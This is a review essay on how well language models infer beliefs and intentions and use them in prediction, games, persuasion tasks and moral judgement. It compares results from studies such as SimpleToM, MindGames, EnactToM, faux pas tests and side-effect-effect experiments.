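| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
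| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-4o almost always answered that the character didn't know, but in half of the stories it predicted that she would act as if she knew. Its score of 15.3% on the last question is too far below chance to be the result of guessing. It consistently judged Mary as though she had known about the mould. People who answered questions on 50 of the stories did about equally well on all three kinds of question.

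If a model wrongly predicts what a character in an altered story will do, it may have misjudged the character's belief, or judged it correctly but failed to use it in the prediction. Asking about both the belief and the action in the same story distinguishes these two errors.

The first column probably overstates the models' ability, however, because SimpleToM has no true-belief controls and the right answer is always "no". The smallest model, a Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, scored 91.8%, while the version with three billion scored 62.1%, so the smaller model's score looks more like a tendency to answer "no" than understanding. Gu and colleagues left out such controls because a model can answer them from the facts alone, but a few would have revealed this tendency.

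Reminders provide better evidence that models fail to use information they can infer. When the researchers added the model's own earlier answer about awareness to the prompt, which gave it no new information, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. GPT-4o improved to 82.8% on behaviour but only to 42.2% on judgement.

Asking for a chain of thought helped less. In one story, Emily hides a venomous snake in a toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the box. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the neighbour would worry about safety and alert animal control, without considering whether the neighbour knew about the snake. When told to think about what each person is aware of, it scored about 87% on both behaviour and judgement questions. Like the models in the thought-tracing experiments, GPT-4o could take the character's point of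 view but often didn't unless made to.

In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) used three fairly small open models to ask whether such failures occur because models lack the ability or because they don't use it. Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters answered 99.4% of the awareness questions correctly, but only 28.9% of the behaviour questions. A reminder raised the behaviour score to 63.2%. Briefly training a small set of added parameters on an answered question just before each test question brought it to 69.7%.

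So most of the gain needed no training, which favours the explanation that the model already had the ability but did not use it. But showing the model an answered question as an example raised its behaviour score to 66.0% and lowered its judgement score from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the model had a general skill that only needed prompting, the same example should not improve one score and lower the other. The scores also depend on the method. Gu and colleagues had found 54.6% on judgement for the same model, and the difference may be because Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities of the listed answers.

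Newer models have not steadily closed this gap. GPT-5 does better than GPT-4o, but on behaviour it only matches Claude 3 Opus, which is more than a year older, and scores 20 points below o1-preview.

### Predicting an opponent and playing against one

In SimpleToM the model is only an observer, but Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, made it a participant. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the difference between the two the knowing-doing gap.

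Their simplest test is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. They measured adaptation by regret, which is the reward the best possible strategy would have earned minus the reward the model earned. A win counts as +1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. If the opponent always plays rock, the best strategy is to always play paper, which earns 1 per round. Random play earns 0 on average, so its regret averages 1 per round.

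The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 predicted 96.8% of the opponent's moves correctly, yet its regret was 0.97 per round, hardly better than random play. Playing the winning reply to each of its own predictions would have cut its regret to about 0.05. Spreading moves evenly makes no sense against an opponent that has played rock fifty times in a row, though it is the standard strategy against an unknown one.

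Telling the model what the opponent was about to play did not fully solve the problem. The newer Llama 3 still had a regret of 0.24 per round, while a simple learning program that had to discover the opponent's habits itself had a lower regret of 0.08.

Continuing a long row of "rock" with another "rock" is what a text predictor does best, and it takes no theory of mind. The result therefore does not show that Llama 2 understood its opponent and ignored that understanding. It does show that good predictions do not guarantee sensible choices, which a test of predictions alone could not reveal.

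A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 showed the opposite pattern. It predicted just 64% of the opponent's moves, but its regret was only 0.07. It was much less reliable against tit-for-tat opponents, whose moves depend on what the model has done. It played one such game nearly perfectly, but in the prisoner's dilemma its regret was 4.79 per round, compared with 0.25 for the learning program.

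GPT-5 copes better with opponents that react. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models play an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, while a program playing the employer chooses whether to inspect. The program adapts to what the employee seems to expect, so a good player has to consider how their past choices look to the employer. In tests from the second half of 2025, GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. It also did better than people at rock, paper, scissors against programs of three levels of sophistication, and adjusted its depth of reasoning to each.

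The older GPT-4.1 also reached the human level in the inspection game when prompted to predict the employer's move first, raising its average payoff from 18.5 to 27.8. But the same prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's payoff from 14.2 to 22.4 even though its predictions were worse than chance. Better play therefore doesn't prove better insight into the opponent. Something else about the prompt must have helped, perhaps by making the model switch moves more often, since groups that switched more tended to earn more.

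### Asking what the other person wants

Persuasion may also require first finding out what the other person believes and wants. In MindGames, a test from *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), the player tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals by revealing true facts about them. A player who reveals everything loses. In one round, the player wants the target to choose proposal A, but the target dislikes fast development and leans towards C. The player can win by revealing only that A slows development and C speeds it up. If the player also reveals what is good about B, the target picks B.

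The target is a program that chooses rationally. In one condition the player sees the target's knowledge and preferences from the start, and in the other the player has to ask the target for them.

| Player | Target's beliefs and desires shown | Player has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| People | 22% | 29% |
| o1-preview | 78% | about 18% |

OpenAI's o1-preview was far better than people at planning with the information but worse at obtaining it. People asked about everything the target knew and wanted in about 40% of games, while no model did so in more than 23%. Instead, o1-preview typically revealed two or three facts in its first message.

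Moore and colleagues infer that people have a causal understanding of other minds that the models lack. Their own follow-up tests support a milder interpretation, at least for o1-preview. It won 80% of games when it had to choose explicitly on each turn between asking and revealing, and 60% after seeing one well-played game. Each figure comes from only 20 games, but a model with no notion that the target's wishes mattered could hardly have used the answers so well. Chatbots may just have a habit of answering at once instead of asking first. That habit is still a weakness in a model that has to deal with people, and tests that use written stories can't detect it because the story already contains everything the model needs.

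### Making someone believe something

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* reverses the Sally-Anne test. The model is given a belief that someone should end up with and must bring it about by moving people and objects, rather than read a story and report what Sally believes. For example, Olivia must end up believing that a laptop is in the desk drawer when it is in the filing cabinet. One solution is to put the laptop in the drawer while she watches, send her out, and then move it to the cabinet. Some goals concern what one person believes about another's belief, and harder tasks combine up to three goals.

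Each task also has a question-and-answer version, in which the model reads a story where the same goals are achieved and answers questions about it. The table covers the 440 tasks that involve a false belief. A model passed only if it achieved every goal or answered every question correctly.

| | Answering questions | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
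| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| People | not tested | 54.8% |

The four models answer questions about equally well, with GPT-5 slightly behind, but GPT-5 is far ahead when they have to act. It also acted successfully on 74 tasks whose questions it got wrong, so it didn't need to be able to answer the questions to act successfully. The researchers don't know why GPT-5 is different. Training models to act as agents is a plausible explanation.

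The comparison with people is less exact, because the 40 participants used a click-and-drag display and made one attempt at each task. People in a pilot had found a text version unexpectedly hard, which led to the use of the display.

The task does require the link between seeing and knowing that GPT-4 missed in the transparent-container stories, because a false belief lasts only if Olivia doesn't see the move. But the model doesn't have to infer anyone's aims, because its goal is given in writing and the characters, who go wherever it sends them, have no aims of their own.

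*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) places several agents in a shared simulated household. Each agent has private information, may be barred from some rooms, and can send only a few messages. On the harder half of the tasks, none of seven leading models completed any task in all three attempts, although on average they correctly answered 45% of questions about what their partners knew.

That contrast exaggerates the gap. It compares the strictest measure of action with an average for answers. The action scores are also lower because the researchers built the harder tasks mainly from examples that models had failed to carry out. On the standard tasks, Gemini Pro succeeded in 39.2% of attempts at acting and 27.5% at answering, and GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both. But o3, an older reasoning model, was clearly better at answering (34.2%) than at acting (12.5%).

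The low scores for acting are a more solid finding than the gap. The researchers had checked that agents could complete every task when every agent had all the information, so the difficulty was coordinating with partners who knew different things. Juneja and colleagues examined a sample of failures by hand and found that 93% came from breakdowns in this coordination, such as an agent not telling its partner a fact that the partner needed and had no way to see.

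## Recognising what a speaker or actor intends

Most of the tests described so far require a model to work out what a character believes or will do. Psychologists usually test the understanding of intention with stories in which a speaker doesn't mean a remark literally. Large models do well on most of these tests, but researchers have seldom altered the stories as Ullman altered the false-belief ones, so it is harder to tell whether the good scores reflect an understanding of intention.

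### Hints, irony, lies and faux pas

Each story in the hinting task ends with an indirect request. For example, a visitor who tells someone standing by a closed window that it is hot probably wants that person to open the window. An answer is correct only if it gives both what the speaker means and what she wants done.

An ironic speaker means roughly the opposite of the literal sentence, for instance when calling a downpour "lovely weather". The same sentence can be a joke or a lie, depending on whether the speaker expects the listener to recognise that it is false or wants them to believe it.

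The psychologist Francesca Happé's Strange Stories (1994) include lies, jokes, misunderstandings and sarcasm. In a white-lie story, a girl who hoped for a rabbit at Christmas unwraps a pile of books and tells her parents she is happy with them. She intends to deceive them, but only to spare their feelings. A double bluff uses the truth to mislead, as when a boy known for lying correctly says where he has hidden a toy because he expects his brother to look somewhere else. The reader has to explain why the character spoke or acted that way, which is a direct question about intention.

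In one of the stories about a faux pas, or unintended insult, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The test therefore measures intention indirectly, through a belief. A reader who realises that Lisa thought the curtains were old can conclude that she did not mean to insult Jill's choice.

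### Three models on five tests

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, the study by Strachan and colleagues that also tried altered false-belief stories on people, was mainly a comparison across five tests. The same three models, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, took each test 15 times. The human sample for this part was 250 people, about 50 per test. (The follow-up experiments brought the total to 1,907.)

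Both people and the models scored almost perfectly on the standard false-belief stories. The table shows the typical difference, in percentage points, between the models' scores and people's on the other tests. The paper labels these figures with the symbol for a test statistic, but they make sense only as differences on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
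| Hints | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| Irony | 0 | −17 | −42 |
| Strange Stories | +13 | −6 | −13 |
| Faux pas | −40 | −80 | +10 |

In the two comparisons where GPT-4's figure is zero, it still had a small but statistically significant advantage over people. It typically tied with them, but some people made mistakes that it didn't. GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from people on hints or the Strange Stories.

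Memorised answers are unlikely to explain GPT-4's results. The researchers wrote new stories for every test that was publicly available, and GPT-4 did about as well on these as on the published ones. The irony test included sincere remarks as controls, which reveal whether a model calls every remark ironic. GPT-3.5 got all the sincere remarks right but missed some of the ironic ones, while Llama 2 made mistakes on both.

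Results on hints vary between studies, though. *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Brunet-Gouet and colleagues in which GPT-4 scored about 67%, compared with about 80% for adults without a psychiatric or developmental condition. GPT-3.5 scored only 40% to 45%, but 60% to 80% when the researchers added cues or asked specifically about the character's intentions. The model often listed several interpretations, and the right one was often among them.

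### Why GPT-4 failed the faux pas test

On the faux pas test, the weakest model beat people and the strongest scored well below them, the reverse of the models' usual order. Others had already found GPT models weak on this test. Shapira, Zwirn and Goldberg (2023), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Perform on Faux Pas Tests?*, reported that models sometimes answered correctly but did poorly overall. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) cites a comparison in which children identified the faux pas in twice as many stories as the models did, and treats it as evidence that models lack advanced reasoning.

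GPT-4's wrong answers suggest a different explanation. It recognised that Jill would feel hurt, but when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it answered that the story didn't make this clear. Only two of 349 responses from the GPT models stated that the speaker knew. GPT-4 was strictly right, because the story never says whether Lisa knew, but her hope that Jill will buy new curtains would be very odd if she knew that Jill just had.

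Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might be unable to infer that Lisa didn't know. It might identify this possibility but rate it no likelier than the alternative. Or it might rate it likelier but still not commit to an answer. To distinguish these, they asked whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then answered correctly every time. GPT-3.5 also improved greatly, though it needed a further prompt on about 3% of items and missed the faux pas on about 9%.

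They conclude that GPT-4 could make the inference but was too cautious to state it as fact. They suspect this caution comes from training meant to stop models from making things up, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

Holl-Etten and colleagues' experiment, from November 2023, supports the same conclusion. They used a version of the test for adults, with instructions designed to stop the models from rambling and listing possibilities. They also scored correctness separately from hedging, so that a "maybe" did not make an answer wrong. GPT-4 came close to the human level, though it still hedged in up to 42% of its responses across the study. By their account, it averaged about 60% in Strachan and colleagues' study, against about 90% for people. Holl-Etten and colleagues also asked why the speaker made the remark, so GPT-4's good result does not depend only on a yes-or-no question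 about knowledge.

The conclusion about caution needs qualification because the reworded question names the right answer as one of two options, so the model no longer has to think of it. The supplement to *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* describes a rescoring of the original answers that gave credit for any mention that the speaker might not have known, which raised scores only slightly. If GPT-4 had usually worked out the right explanation but declined to endorse it, it would probably have mentioned that explanation more often.

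GPT-4 also explained its answers poorly. Its most common kind of elaboration was circular, such as saying that Lisa probably did not know the curtains were new because she spoke without realising that Jill had just bought them. It rarely gave explanations that went beyond the story, such as that Lisa would have been more tactful if she had known. However, the researchers did not ask people the reworded question, and people's explanations might be circular too.

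The more serious problem is that the speaker in a faux pas story never knows the fact that makes the remark hurtful. A model that always answers that the speaker didn't know therefore gets full marks on both the original question and the reworded one. False-belief stories without true-belief controls have the same flaw.

### What happened when the speaker might have known

To close this gap, Strachan and colleagues wrote six new stories with three endings each. In one story, Michael goes to a school reunion and meets Amanda, who was in his English class when he was an awkward teenager who wrote poetry. In the faux pas version, she tells him about an awkward boy who wrote poetry and says she hopes the boy won't turn up. In the neutral version, she asks where the bar is. In the third version, she asks, "Do you still write poetry?", which implies that she has recognised him. The question each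 time is whether Amanda more likely knew or did not know that Michael was the boy from her class.

The 900 people in this experiment each read one version of one story, and their answers varied with the ending. So did those of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 answered "didn't know" more often after the tactless remark than after the neutral one, but it did not distinguish the neutral remark from the one implying that Amanda knew. It had earned its top score on the original test, where the correct answer was always "didn't know".

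Each story also came with the question of whether anyone had said something they should not have. The table shows how often the answer was yes.

| | Faux pas | Neutral remark | Remark implying knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 15% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 71% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Llama 2 found something objectionable even in Amanda's question about the bar. Strachan and colleagues therefore suspect that its success on the faux pas test was illusory and came from a bias towards attributing ignorance. This seems right, although its answers differed between the tactless and the neutral remarks, so they depended at least partly on the stories.

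GPT-4's figures are very close to people's, but it still declined more often to choose an answer about what the speaker knew. After the neutral remark, which gives almost no evidence either way, it declined in 42 of 90 answers, compared with 28 of 303 for people. Declining is arguably the better response there. GPT-4 also declined in 17 of 90 answers when the remark implied that the speaker knew, which is harder to defend. None of the 298 people who read those versions were unsure.

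People probably noticed the offence despite their lower score in the first column. In the original test, some took the question to be about blame and answered that the speaker did nothing wrong because he had forgotten the relevant fact.

### Strange Stories in 2023 and 2025

Language models had early success with the Strange Stories. Van Duijn and colleagues gave seven of them to 11 models in the spring of 2023. The stories covered a lie, pretend play, a practical joke, a white lie, a misunderstanding, sarcasm and a double bluff, roughly in order of difficulty. The models had to judge whether what the character said was true and then explain why the character said it. The explanation earned up to two of the three points.

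GPT-4 was nearly perfect throughout. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 scored about the same as the children on the lie story and well above them on the rest, because the children's scores fell more steeply as the stories got harder. The smallest model, Falcon with seven billion parameters, did worst.

The comparison with children is weaker than it looks. Only the younger group, aged seven and eight, took the Strange Stories test, and they had to read the stories on a screen and type their answers. They averaged just 45% on the ordinary Sally-Anne story, counting their explanations, although much younger children normally pass it. Reading and typing probably lowered their scores on both tests.

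The older group took a different test, with nested questions about who thought or wanted what. In one of its stories, Helen sends her new classmate Sam to the wrong place for stamps, and Sam wonders whether she is playing a prank or is just mistaken. Nearly all the models scored below the children, with GPT-4 the main exception. GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised this version of the test, because Van Duijn and colleagues had not published it before.

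In 2025, de Haan and colleagues gave the Strange Stories to newer models, which made few mistakes. GPT-5, DeepSeek's R1, Grok-3-mini and Claude (with reasoning on or off) all got full marks on lies, pretend play, jokes, white lies and misunderstandings. GPT-5 also got full marks on the rest. Claude with reasoning and Grok-3-mini scored 0.83 on sarcasm. On double bluffs, R1 and Claude with reasoning scored 0.83, and Claude without reasoning scored 0.67. These lost marks all came from two stories.

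In the sarcasm story, a father asks his son to clean the kitchen. The son decides to clean inside the cabinets too, and a pack of flour falls out and bursts all over the room. The father walks in and says, "Wow, everything is so clean now!" Claude and Grok-3-mini considered sarcasm but decided that the father had looked at the clean part of the kitchen and not yet noticed the flour.

That answer is clearly worse than the intended one, though not absurd. A man who walks into a kitchen covered in flour will see the flour, and his "everything" is hard to take seriously. De Haan and colleagues attribute the mistake to models' inability to picture the scene, as they do with Adu's flower. In both stories, the models treat someone as unaware of something in plain view. In the kitchen story, this changes the father's intention, because a man who has not seen the mess is giving sincere praise. Adding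 that the father looks at the flour before he speaks could test this explanation.

In the double-bluff story, a very clever hide-and-seek player wants to avoid being found immediately and can hide in a shed or behind a tree. The shed conceals him better but is the obvious place to look. He chooses the shed. According to the answer key, he expects the seeker to assume that someone so clever would avoid it. The models that lost marks discussed this explanation but answered that he chose the shed because it hid him better.

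This answer is reasonable, and I would not count it against the models. In the story, one advantage of the shed is better concealment, and a player who wanted that would make the same choice. Only the remark about his cleverness favours the double bluff. Neither de Haan and colleagues nor van Duijn and colleagues gave the story to adults, so nobody knows how many would give the official answer.

Reasoning made no overall difference here, because without it Claude did better on sarcasm and worse on double bluffs by the same amount. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the stories are too straightforward for a long chain of thought to help, and near-perfect scores leave little room for improvement.

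### Altering the stories

There is much less evidence on altered intention stories than on altered belief stories. Nickel and colleagues alone asked models more than a thousand questions about altered false-belief tasks. For intention, the closest equivalent is Strachan and colleagues' six stories about what a speaker knew, which they gave to three models from 2023.

Most other alterations preserve the answer. Van Duijn and colleagues rewrote each Strange Story twice, first with new names and objects and then as a new story of the same type, such as another white lie. The changes lowered the scores of two smaller models, Flan-T5 and an instruction-trained Falcon, but hardly affected the larger ones, so the larger models had not simply memorised the published wording. But a model that has learned that people praise disappointing presents out of politeness would pass all three versions of the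 rabbit story. Detecting this would require a version in which the girl really had wanted books.

Bujka, Lukács and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?*, made more systematic changes to the stories. They removed clues or added irrelevant, potentially distracting details, and kept the question the same. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and three smaller models (Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Microsoft's Phi 3), along with 30 Hungarian students fluent in English. The added details did not significantly lower the scores of the students or any model. Removing clues lowered the scores of the three smaller models, but had no significant effect on the students or the two GPT models.

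Bujka and colleagues take the smaller models' decline as a sign that the models rely on superficial cues. That doesn't follow, because the clues the researchers removed were relevant, and a reader who reasons from evidence should also do worse with less of it. The students' steady scores somewhat support the researchers' interpretation. But the analysis pools all 34 stories, and only eight are about what a person was thinking. The others concern animals or physical events, so the smaller models may have lost most of their marks on questions unrelated to intention.

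Average scores on larger collections of stories can't show whether a model would change its answer about a speaker's intention if one relevant fact changed. *CogToM* (2026) has seven kinds of task on intention, including hints, persuasion and figures of speech. *ToMBench* (2024) covers eight tasks, on which people averaged 85.4% and the best GPT-4 model 75.3%. GPT-4 scored higher than people on the false-belief stories despite its lower average, so success with false beliefs does not guarantee success on other tasks.

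Even Strachan and colleagues' six stories don't test this directly. They changed the remark, but the version that implied knowledge was friendly, so Amanda never insults Michael on purpose. In Shapira and colleagues' example, a guest tells his hosts that he likes all cakes except apple pie, not realising that they have baked one for him. Replacing the pie with a cheesecake would make the remark harmless, but it would change only the remark's effect, since the guest intends no offence in either version.

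There seem to be no published results from a test that keeps Lisa's insult word for word and changes only what she knew. In one version, she would never have seen the curtains before, so her remark would be an accident. In the other, she would have been in the shop when Jill chose them, so it would look deliberate. A model biased towards answering that the speaker didn't know, as Llama 2 was, would produce answers excusing her in both versions. If a model's answers depended only on the hurt she caused, they would blame her in both.

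## Using intention to judge harm, blame and deception

A model can identify what someone intended and still fail to use it when judging them. GPT-4o correctly identified that Mary didn't know about the mould in her can of Pringles, yet usually judged her as though she did. A test of moral judgement therefore has to measure how much the model's judgement changes when the person's intention changes.

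### Crossing intent with outcome

Psychologists measure this with four versions of one story, which combine a harmless or harmful intent with a harmless or harmful outcome. Gaboriaud and colleagues used a story in which Cindy orders a cocktail for Valerie before Valerie drives home. One sentence describes what Cindy thought was in the drink, and a later one describes what happened to Valerie.

| | Valerie gets home safely | Valerie is unfit to drive and crashes |
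|---|---|---|
| **Cindy thought the drink had no alcohol** | No harm | Accident |
| **Cindy thought the drink had alcohol** | Failed attempt | Intended harm |

The accident and the failed attempt are the informative versions because in each, either the intent or the outcome is harmful, but not both. Someone who judges only by outcome will punish the accident as severely as the intended harm and let Cindy off for the failed attempt, while someone who judges only by intent will excuse the accident and punish the failed attempt in full. Both would give the same answer on the other two versions.

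Gaboriaud and colleagues found that both intent and outcome affect how much people punish. They had 80 psychology students in France read one version of each of 60 such stories and give the main character between zero and six penalty tokens, once after reading what the character thought and again after reading the outcome.

In earlier research, intent often counts for more than outcome in people's moral judgments, but the balance depends on the question. Outcome matters very little when people judge whether an act was wrong or permissible, and much more when they decide on blame or punishment. So it would be a mistake to compare a model's answers about wrongness with people's answers about punishment.

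The researchers also added two versions in which Valerie is fit to drive but crashes because she hits an animal. Cindy may have thought the drink was alcoholic, but she didn't cause the harm to Valerie. The students' punishments also depended on whether the character had caused the harm, and this changed how much intent counted. A model that only added up bad intentions and bad outcomes would not reproduce this pattern.

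### Rewordings that change the purpose

Research on models has mostly varied one part of this design at a time. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made small changes to 30 one-sentence descriptions of good and bad acts, sometimes altering a single letter. They asked 374 Americans and four models to rate how ethical each act was, from −4 to +4. Each person saw either the original or the reworded items.

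The table shows the average ratings from people and from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, before and after five of the changes.

| Original act | Change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him | "shame" becomes "shave" | −2.94 to 0.48 | −3.90 to −3.82 |
| Found a briefcase and tried to locate its owner | "owner" becomes "key" | 3.36 to −0.47 | 3.64 to 3.74 |
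| Took a shortcut in a marathon in order to win | Ran on the course instead | −2.51 to 1.22 | −3.80 to −3.90 |
| Campaigned to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | "wrongfully" becomes "rightfully" | 2.60 to −1.35 | 3.86 to 3.81 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats | "stray cats" becomes "rats" | −2.78 to 1.24 | −3.96 to −1.59 |

The first two changes alter what the person is trying to do. They moved people's ratings by more than three points but barely moved GPT-4o-mini's. In the marathon item, the runner wants to win in both versions and only the cheating is removed, but GPT-4o-mini still rated the honest runner as harshly as the cheat. Its trouble therefore extended beyond intention, and it seems to have overlooked many kinds of small but important changes.

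Across all 30 items, people's ratings shifted by an average of 2.20 points. The average shift was 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and 1.25 for Centaur, a version of Llama trained on the results of psychology experiments. On the original items, each model's ratings had a correlation of at least 0.97 with people's, so a test using only those items would have suggested that the models judged almost exactly as people do.

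Some of the reworded items are very strange. One is about closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito, and another is about shaving an elder, which a reader could easily take for a typing error. The instructions told both people and models that odd words were not mistakes, but a model might still have corrected "shave" to "shame". That would be a failure to follow instructions, and would reveal little about how an act's purpose affects the model's rating when it reads the item correctly. Asking the models to restate each act before rating it would have helped to distinguish misreadings from judgments of the act as written.

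The paper's title also claims more than the results can support. Schröder and colleagues tested only four older models, none of them reasoning models. The evidence is weaker for Llama and Centaur than for the GPT models, because the correlation between their ratings of the original and reworded items was higher than people's, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

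### Similar verdicts, different motives

A model can also make human-like moral judgments while attributing different motives than people do. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, used a story about a physician who learns of fraudulent billing and either keeps silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two groups, of 125 and 742 people, had already rated the physician's moral character and four possible motives: duty, a wish to help others, self-interest and a wish to harm a colleague.

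Wu and Dreher gave the same task to five models, with 200 simulated respondents for each condition. The table shows the average change in ratings on a six-point scale when the physician reported the fraud instead of keeping silent. The human figures are from the smaller group.

| | Moral character | Helping others | Hostility | Duty | Self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.23 | −0.01 | +0.66 | +2.55 | −0.80 |
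| GPT-4o | +2.27 | +2.60 | −0.15 | +3.62 | −0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.21 | +2.15 | +0.49 | +4.95 | −2.76 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +2.61 | +3.52 | −0.38 | +3.93 | −3.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.12 | +1.74 | −0.20 | +1.74 | −1.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.62 | +0.65 | +0.26 | +0.62 | −0.31 |

Both people and models judged the physician more favorably for reporting the fraud than for staying silent. But people judged the whistleblower to be more hostile than the silent physician and no more motivated to help others. All five models judged the whistleblower to be more motivated to help, and three judged the whistleblower to be less hostile.

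The story leaves the physician's motive open, so neither view is clearly correct. Reporting fraud helps whoever is paying the bills, so the models' charitable reading is reasonable. People may have thought that a physician who kept quiet was helping a colleague. The difference still matters if a company uses a model to assess real complaints, since a model that treats whistleblowers as altruists could miss a malicious accusation.

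Wu and Dreher also checked whether respondents who saw more hostility thought less of the physician's character. People did, but the link was significantly weaker in four of the five models and almost absent in some. This comes closer to measuring how much weight models give to motive. Even where these models' ratings implied a hostile motive, that motive hardly lowered their ratings of the physician's character.

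That result calls for some caution because the models gave many ratings at the top of the scale, which leaves little variation for a motive to explain. Depending on the model, 45% to 71% of responses gave the maximum score to all three questions about duty. People and models also rated motives and character together, so nobody can tell from the ratings whether the judgement about motive came first.

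High correlations can hide even larger failures. Llama's average character ratings correlated at 0.92 with those of the smaller human group, but it rated the silent physician (4.09) and the one who went to the newspaper (4.08) almost the same. With only four conditions to compare, a model can miss one of the main contrasts and still correlate highly with human ratings.

### The side-effect effect

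Judgements of intention can also depend on whether the result is good or bad. The philosopher Joshua Knobe showed this in 2003 with a story that Futility Closet's *The Knobe Effect* (2010) reproduces. A vice president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the harm and only wants profit. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. 82% of people said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally.

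In the other version, the programme will *help* the environment, and the chairman cares just as little. Most people answer that he did not help it intentionally. His attitude and aim are the same in both versions, and the only difference is whether the side effect is good or bad. This asymmetry is called the side-effect effect, or the Knobe effect.

Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested open models for this bias using 80 short scenarios, half with a harmful side effect and half with a helpful one. In one scenario, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing it will kill babies and not caring. The model answers on a scale from 0 to 10 whether Bill intentionally caused the deaths. The researchers ran every scenario 283 times on each model and compared base models, trained only to predict text,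 with fine-tuned versions, trained further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer.

| Model | Gap in base version | Fine-tuned: harmful effect | Fine-tuned: helpful effect | Gap in fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.05 | 6.97 | 5.27 | 1.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.09 | 7.76 | 4.68 | 3.08 |
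| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |
| People | | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |

The human figures are only a rough guide because they come from an earlier experiment in which 22 people rated 20 of the 80 scenarios. All the fine-tuned models showed the effect, and in the largest Gemma it was nearly twice as large as in people. The gap was wider in this model than in the nine-billion-parameter Gemma because it rated helpful side effects as much less intentional, while its ratings for harmful ones were almost the same.

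Raimondi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning introduces the bias, but base models may just be bad at answering questions on a scale. A model whose ratings barely depend on the story will average about the same for harmful and helpful effects, and most of the base models' averages were between 3.5 and 5.6. Fine-tuning may have taught the models to answer the question, which revealed an asymmetry they already had. It would help to settle this if researchers tested whether the base models can rate plainly deliberate acts differently from plainly accidental ones.

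*Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5, when asked how much praise or blame the chairman deserved, gave the maximum blame for the harm in every run and the maximum praise for the help in 99.2% of runs. People usually give such a chairman little credit for the help. GPT-3.5 may have looked only at the outcome, since it praised him for a benefit he had just said he didn't care about. But its answers were so uniform that it may instead have favoured the most extreme option, whatever the story.

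Language models often exaggerate the effects found in people in experiments like these. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated eight psychological studies with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*. GPT-4 matched people most closely overall, but the models' agreement with people varied from study to study. Even when their answers correlated strongly with human ones, the models tended to show larger effects, partly because their answers varied less than people's.

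It is unclear whether a model should show the side-effect effect. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (2024) notes that most legal systems tie guilt closely to intention, and suggests holding models to a more objective standard than people. On this view, a bad outcome should not make a model more likely to conclude that somebody meant it.

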